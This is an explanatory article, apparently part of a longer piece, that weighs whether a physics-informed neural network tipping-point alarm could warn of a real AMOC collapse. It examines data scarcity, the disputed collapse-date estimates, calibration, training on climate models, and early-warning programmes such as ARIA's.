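No common benchmark includes the physics alarm. Masuda writes that comparisons across modern methods are "largely lacking". The closest to a common benchmark is TipBox, a collection of test systems that Sevinchan and colleagues built for TipPFN. They used it to compare TipPFN with three older neural networks, a general-purpose network for tabular data, and the traditional signals, but not with the physics alarm or Patel and Ott's method.

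Adding the physics alarm to TipBox would take some work. The alarm needs enough data to train a network for each system, but TipBox's records are short, and some of its real datasets have no known equations. TipBox also scores methods only on whether they separate runs that tip from runs that don't, not on the accuracy of a predicted date, which is the physics alarm's main output.

The AMOC box model would be a good first test. Its equations are known, so the physics loss is easy to compute, and Zhang and colleagues have already simulated 20,000 runs for each forcing scenario. Varying the alarm threshold would give a score that can be compared with the classifiers' scores, and the runs that collapse would show the error in the predicted tipping date. Because some runs collapse and others survive under identical forcing, the test would also show how much worse the alarm performs when noise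 helps cause the tipping.

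## Could it warn of a real climate tipping point?

The method could not give a trustworthy warning of a real climate tipping point today. Outside a simulation, a forecaster needs enough detailed pre-tipping data to train the network, a physical law that applies to whatever the data measure, a calibration set and, for many laws, the future path of the forcing. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a good test case because scientists monitor it continuously and several have already tried to predict when it will collapse. The AMOC falls short on all four requirements. Its long record is indirect and doesn't follow a simple physical law, and its direct record covers little more than two decades.

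### How much data is there?

The longest continuous direct record of the circulation comes from the RAPID array, a line of moored instruments across the Atlantic at 26.5 degrees north that began operating in April 2004. A second array, OSNAP, has measured the circulation further north since 2014. For the half-century before RAPID, scientists have only measurements from a handful of ship crossings near the same latitude. Those measurements can't establish a trend, because the circulation varies too much over short periods. RAPID recorded values from about 4 to 35 sverdrups in its first year alone.

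Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues suggest 1,000 training pairs for simple dynamics and 10,000 for complex ones. Cutting 22 years of data into more pairs shortens the time each pair covers, so the network needs more steps to forecast equally far ahead. The longest tipping forecast the team has reported took 200 steps.

| Length of each stretch | Training pairs in 22 years | Time covered by 200 steps |
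|---|---|---|
| 19 hours | about 10,000 | 5 months |
| 8 days | about 1,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 month | 263 | 17 years |
| 1 year | 21 | 200 years |

A warning decades ahead would need stretches of several months, which leaves fewer than 100 pairs. The shortest stretches wouldn't help much anyway, because RAPID's standard data are smoothed to remove changes lasting less than about ten days. Overlapping stretches would increase the number of pairs but add little information.

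The record also contains little of the slow drift that the network has to learn. The AMOC weakened by about 30 per cent for roughly a year in 2009 and 2010, then largely recovered. Swings like this make any long-term decline hard to see. Patel and Ott's network failed on the Lorenz system when the noise-free training data contained too little drift, even though the system was already close to its tipping point.

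A single line of instruments also measures only a small part of the system. The AMOC depends on dense water sinking thousands of kilometres north of RAPID, so two periods that look alike at 26.5 degrees north can develop differently. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues call this kind of learning problem ill-posed, meaning the data don't determine a single right answer. The network may be able to use its memory to recover some of the missing information, but it would have only 22 years of data from which to learn to do so.

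### Can the longer record give a date?

To look further back, scientists use indirect measurements called fingerprints. The most common one is the sea surface temperature south of Greenland, where a weaker AMOC delivers less heat. Ships have measured temperatures there since the nineteenth century.

In 2023, Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen estimated when the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would collapse, using a temperature fingerprint covering 1870 to 2020. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the global average temperature change from the sea surface temperature in the subpolar North Atlantic. They assumed that the AMOC was approaching a saddle-node bifurcation, as in dx/dt = r − x², and that the forcing had moved towards it at a steady rate since 1924. They estimated that the collapse would happen around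 the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095.

The simple equation shows how sensitive such a date is. A disturbance fades at a rate of 2√r, so the square of that rate, 4r, falls in a straight line if r does. A forecaster can estimate the rate from the record's autocorrelation and extend the line to zero. Suppose the record covers a century:

| Fall in the squared rate over the century | Further time until it reaches zero |
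|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 67 years |
| 50 per cent | 100 years |
| 30 per cent | 233 years |
| 10 per cent | 900 years |

A moderate error in the estimated fall can therefore move the date by centuries, and a small fall is hard to distinguish from none.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping time from historical data. They objected to the assumptions behind the extrapolation, to the use of one fingerprint to represent the whole circulation, and to the way researchers had filled gaps in the temperature record. Filled values are usually smoother than real ones, so the variance can rise as real measurements replace them over the decades, even if the ocean is stable. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for these uncertainties, the estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065.

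In 2024, Emma Smolders, René van Westen and Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University also estimated when the AMOC would collapse, using salinity at a South Atlantic location they chose with the help of a climate model that simulates a collapse. Their average estimate was 2050, with a likely range of 2037 to 2064. Li and colleagues also estimated a date with their reservoir-computing method. A better choice of fingerprint may answer one of Ben-Yami's objections, but both estimates still depend on extending a trend beyond the data. Ben-Yami and colleagues have the stronger case. A collapse this century is possible, but these dates aren't reliable enough to plan around.

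Ben-Yami, Sebastian Bathiany and Niklas Boers, who all worked on the 2024 critique, also worked with Zhang and colleagues on the AMOC classifier, which estimates the probability of a collapse rather than its date.

The physics alarm would avoid part of this dispute because it doesn't extend a trend in variance. But it couldn't use the 150-year record. The fingerprint is a difference between two average temperatures, and no conservation law determines how that difference changes, so a physics loss can't be computed from it.

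### Which law could a forecaster check?

RAPID does offer a law, the conservation of mass. Scientists divide the flow across the array into parts, which have roughly these average strengths in sverdrups, with northward flow positive:

32 (Florida Current) + 4 (wind-driven surface flow) − 19 (upper ocean) − 17 (deep ocean) = 0

If a network forecast 30 for the Florida Current and left the other parts unchanged, the total would be −2, and the physics loss would register the error.

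This check has two problems. RAPID's scientists can't measure every part independently, so they adjust the calculated flow to make the total zero, which means the law holds in the data partly because they imposed it. The total can also be zero in very different futures. If the deep flow weakened from 17 to 5 and the southward flow in the upper ocean strengthened from 19 to 31, the total would still be zero, although the overturning would have lost most of its strength. A network that wrongly predicted a healthy AMOC could pass the check just as easily.

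The rule from the wing test would be harder to apply. Seawater hardly compresses, so it can't pile up or thin out anywhere in the ocean, whatever the carbon dioxide concentration. But checking this requires the velocity in all three directions at every point, and large-scale vertical flow in the ocean is usually too slow to measure directly. Conservation of salt would be more informative about the AMOC's stability, but a forecaster would need to know the salinity throughout the North Atlantic and the currents that carry the salt.

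Ocean reanalyses provide such fields by correcting a computer model with the available observations. Each correction can add or remove heat and salt, so the budgets often don't balance. The corrections also change as the observing system improves, for example when automatic floats began to spread through the oceans around 2000. A network trained on this data would learn some of these artificial changes. Its physics loss would already be higher before any tipping point, and a change in the instruments could look like a change in the ocean.

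### The forcing and the calibration set

Any salt budget for a future year includes rain, evaporation, river water and melting ice. Each depends on the climate as well as on emissions, so choosing a path for carbon dioxide isn't enough to determine them. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues criticize some reservoir-computing methods on similar grounds, because a real system may have several outside influences that are difficult to estimate or even identify. The criticism also applies to their own alarm whenever its law includes the forcing. A forecaster could compute the alarm for several scenarios, but each warning would depend on its scenario, and the warnings might conflict.

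Calibration would be harder still. Suppose a forecaster trains the network on the first ten years of RAPID data and wants to forecast ten years ahead. A calibration forecast counts as pre-tipping only once its target date has passed without a collapse. Out of 22 years, that leaves two years of starting dates, or 24 monthly forecasts. With the team's formula and δ = 0.001, the smallest possible false-alarm rate is

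√(ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 24)) = 0.40

A threshold that permits false alarms 40 per cent of the time would be useless. The standard conformal rule would allow a rate of 4 per cent with the same 24 forecasts, but only if the forecasts were exchangeable. Ten-year forecasts that start a month apart cover almost the same period, so they amount to little more than one or two independent forecasts.

### Could climate models supply the missing data?

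A forecaster could instead train the network on a full climate model, which divides the whole atmosphere and ocean into a grid. Such a model provides every variable, has known forcing, and can run for thousands of simulated years. Its budgets also balance much better than those of a reanalysis. Hillier and colleagues present their AMOC network as a step in this direction and a substitute for computationally demanding Earth system simulations, but they have so far trained it only on a box model. Other researchers have begun testing reservoir computers on projections from an earlier generation of full climate models.

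Enough data of this kind already exist for a first trial. In 2024, van Westen and colleagues published a run of a full climate model in which the AMOC collapsed after they had slowly added fresh water for more than 1,700 simulated years. Dividing the period before the collapse into one-year stretches would give about 1,700 training pairs, and dividing it into months would give about 20,000. A network would still need more runs for calibration, and each run takes a lot of supercomputer time.

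Climate models differ on whether and when the AMOC tips. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues examined 34 models under extreme conditions, including a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The AMOC weakened but didn't collapse completely in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at runs that continue beyond 2100. The deep overturning in the northern Atlantic shut down in all nine models with high emissions. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a collapse, since a weak, shallow circulation can survive after the deep one has stopped. The models also differ in how much warming or fresh water the AMOC can absorb before it collapses.

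Because the physics alarm needs only pre-tipping data, a climate model with the wrong tipping threshold could still be useful if it behaved realistically before that point. But the network would also learn the model's errors. If it then started from real observations, it might break the physical law immediately because the real Atlantic differs from the simulated one. If the climate model were too stable, its training runs could include strong warming without a collapse, and the network might keep predicting a healthy AMOC after the real one had tipped.

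A useful experiment would be to train the network on one climate model and forecast the tipping point of another. The wing test gives some reason to think this could work, since a network trained at one Reynolds number forecast a stall at a higher one. It would be equally useful to test the network on models in which the AMOC survives, because any collapse it forecast there would be a false alarm. If the predicted dates varied by centuries depending on the training model, a forecast for the real Atlantic would be at least as uncertain.

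### What happens to neural networks in a new climate?

Climate scientists were discussing the same weakness in late 2026, mostly in networks that imitate weather and climate models. In *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a Carbon Brief article, Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office says that AI weather models succeed over short periods for which there is plenty of data, whereas climate projections concern conditions outside the observed record. He sees more promise in using AI to imitate or speed up existing climate models than in relying on data alone. William Collins of the University of East Anglia calls the lack of data about the future "the central challenge" for the field.

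The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, describes a direct test of this. A project called AIMIP compares networks that imitate the atmosphere and were trained on ERA5, the reconstruction of recent weather that Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues cite as the modern climate record. The networks do well on short forecasts, but when researchers raise the ocean temperature uniformly, the networks' responses differ widely and are mostly unreliable. Schmidt explains that the networks learn correlations, and their predictions depend on those correlations persisting. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network may keep the air temperature steady when it should rise.

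Schmidt adds that many machine-learning models that perform well in familiar conditions fail to conserve energy once researchers apply a forcing. This evidence from much larger systems is encouraging for the physics alarm, which relies on networks breaking physical laws in unfamiliar conditions. But raising the ocean temperature is not a tipping point. If ordinary warming makes a network violate the conservation of energy, the alarm could go off decades too early, or in a climate with no tipping point ahead. And because the networks respond so differently from one another, the date of the warning could depend on which one a forecaster used.

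Better training may reduce the problem. At a workshop in Seattle shortly before Schmidt wrote, researchers presented results suggesting that networks learn cause and effect better from complex, nearly random changes in ocean temperature that never occur in nature. Climate scientists would have to run their physics-based models in new ways to produce this training data. A network that could handle ordinary warming would be a much better basis for the alarm, because its failures would be more likely to indicate a real tipping point.

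*AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago, is more optimistic about weather forecasting. It reports that the models can predict such events by learning from other regions. That doesn't help much with the AMOC, because there is only one Atlantic to learn from. It might help with low clouds, which already break up when air carries them over warmer water, but a network that had learned to predict the break-up correctly wouldn't set off the method's alarm.

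Faster physics-based models could also change what the method is used for. According to Schmidt, AI agents recently translated a full ocean model into code that runs on graphics processors, quickly and without compromising the physics. Training runs would take less computing time, but the network's speed would also be less of an advantage. Schmidt says scientists trust imitations of physics-based models largely because they can check them against the original. Similarly, the physics alarm could quickly search for dangerous scenarios, which a full climate model would then test. A false alarm would waste some computer time instead of causing a public scare.

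### Does success in a simulation count?

A week after Caltech announced the method, Willis Eschenbach attacked it on *Watts Up With That?*, a climate-sceptic blog. In *Models Model Modeled Tipping Points* (2026), he imagines writing one program that simulates a horse race and another that correctly predicts the winner. The analogy implies that we learn nothing about the real world by predicting a simulation.

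The 11-day error comes from a five-equation cloud model and isn't an estimate of the error for real clouds, especially since the team checked its forecasts against the same equations that had produced the data. Nobody has yet shown that the alarm works on measurements of any kind.

But the team's main claim is the more modest one that a network trained only on pre-tipping data, combined with a physical law, can forecast tipping points in several simulated systems. Simulations are a sensible place to test that claim because the true tipping time is known and the experiment can be repeated. A method that failed on the Lorenz equations would also be unlikely to work in the Atlantic. Simulations can expose weaknesses too, such as the late alarm in the fastest wing test.

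The horse race is also a poor comparison for some of the tests. Someone could invent its rules without knowing anything about horses, whereas engineers have tested the equations of airflow against experiments for generations. How much we can learn about the world from a simulation depends on how well it represents the relevant physics. The wing simulation is a better guide than the cloud model, though treating air as two-dimensional is a serious simplification.

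A good next step would be to test the method in a wind or water tunnel. Engineers can photograph tiny particles in the flow to measure its velocity across a slice, and they can make the same wing stall hundreds of times. The experiment would include real measurement errors and provide enough runs for calibration. Success wouldn't show that the method's warnings work for the climate, but it would answer the criticism that the method has only predicted the behavior of simulations.

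### What would a warning be for?

In June 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on tipping points in the Earth system. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which contributed to the work, reports in *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026) that the exact timing and thresholds of individual tipping points remain uncertain, but the risks generally increase with warming. The board's central argument is that governments should make decisions under deep uncertainty, over long periods, about changes that may be hard to reverse.

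The United Nations University's summary of the brief mentions improved methods for assessing these risks, but not AI or forecasts of particular dates. It recommends better ways to anticipate risks and a greater capacity to gather and combine many kinds of scientific information, which could come to include warnings from the Caltech-led method. Governments already have a reason to cut emissions without such warnings, because the risk rises with every increment of warming. A reliable date would be more useful for adaptation, such as deciding when farmers in northern Europe should prepare for a colder climate.

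### Who is building a warning system?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, runs what may be the largest programme aimed specifically at this problem. The programme's directors, Gemma Bale and Sarah Bohndiek (2024), set out the plan in *Towards an early warning system for climate tipping points*. The programme focuses on the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre, a rotating system of currents south of Greenland that is closely connected to the AMOC. Its budget is £81 million according to ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points*, but £114 million according to another ARIA page, which describes 25 teams with experts in fields from climate science to optics and nuclear physics.

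The teams are designing affordable sensors, deploying new and existing instruments in Greenland and the gyre, and developing new models. This is a more complete approach than a forecasting algorithm alone. The measurements could eventually help a method like the physics alarm, which needs detailed fields and a law it can check against them. But new sensors can't provide data from past decades, so for a long time any neural network would still have to be trained mostly on simulations.

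The warning system was still being designed in 2026. In *Sandpit Workshop 2026* (2026), PROMOTE, one of the programme's projects, invited researchers to Southampton from July 1 to 3 to work out the essential components of a system for the subpolar gyre. By then, some projects had promising preliminary results on signs that might precede a tipping point. In August, ARIA (2026) described the gyre as its early demonstrator and said it was designing the system with potential users. It also invited applications, due December 2, from co-funders and others who could help turn the work into a lasting service.

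In an article for WWF, ARIA writes that warning systems already exist for tsunamis, but that one for climate tipping points "may not even be possible". This is because the best observations are still at an early stage, and the best climate models take a lot of computing power to run and have poorly understood uncertainties. A faster network could reduce the computing needed, but it would still have the uncertainties of whichever model it was trained on.
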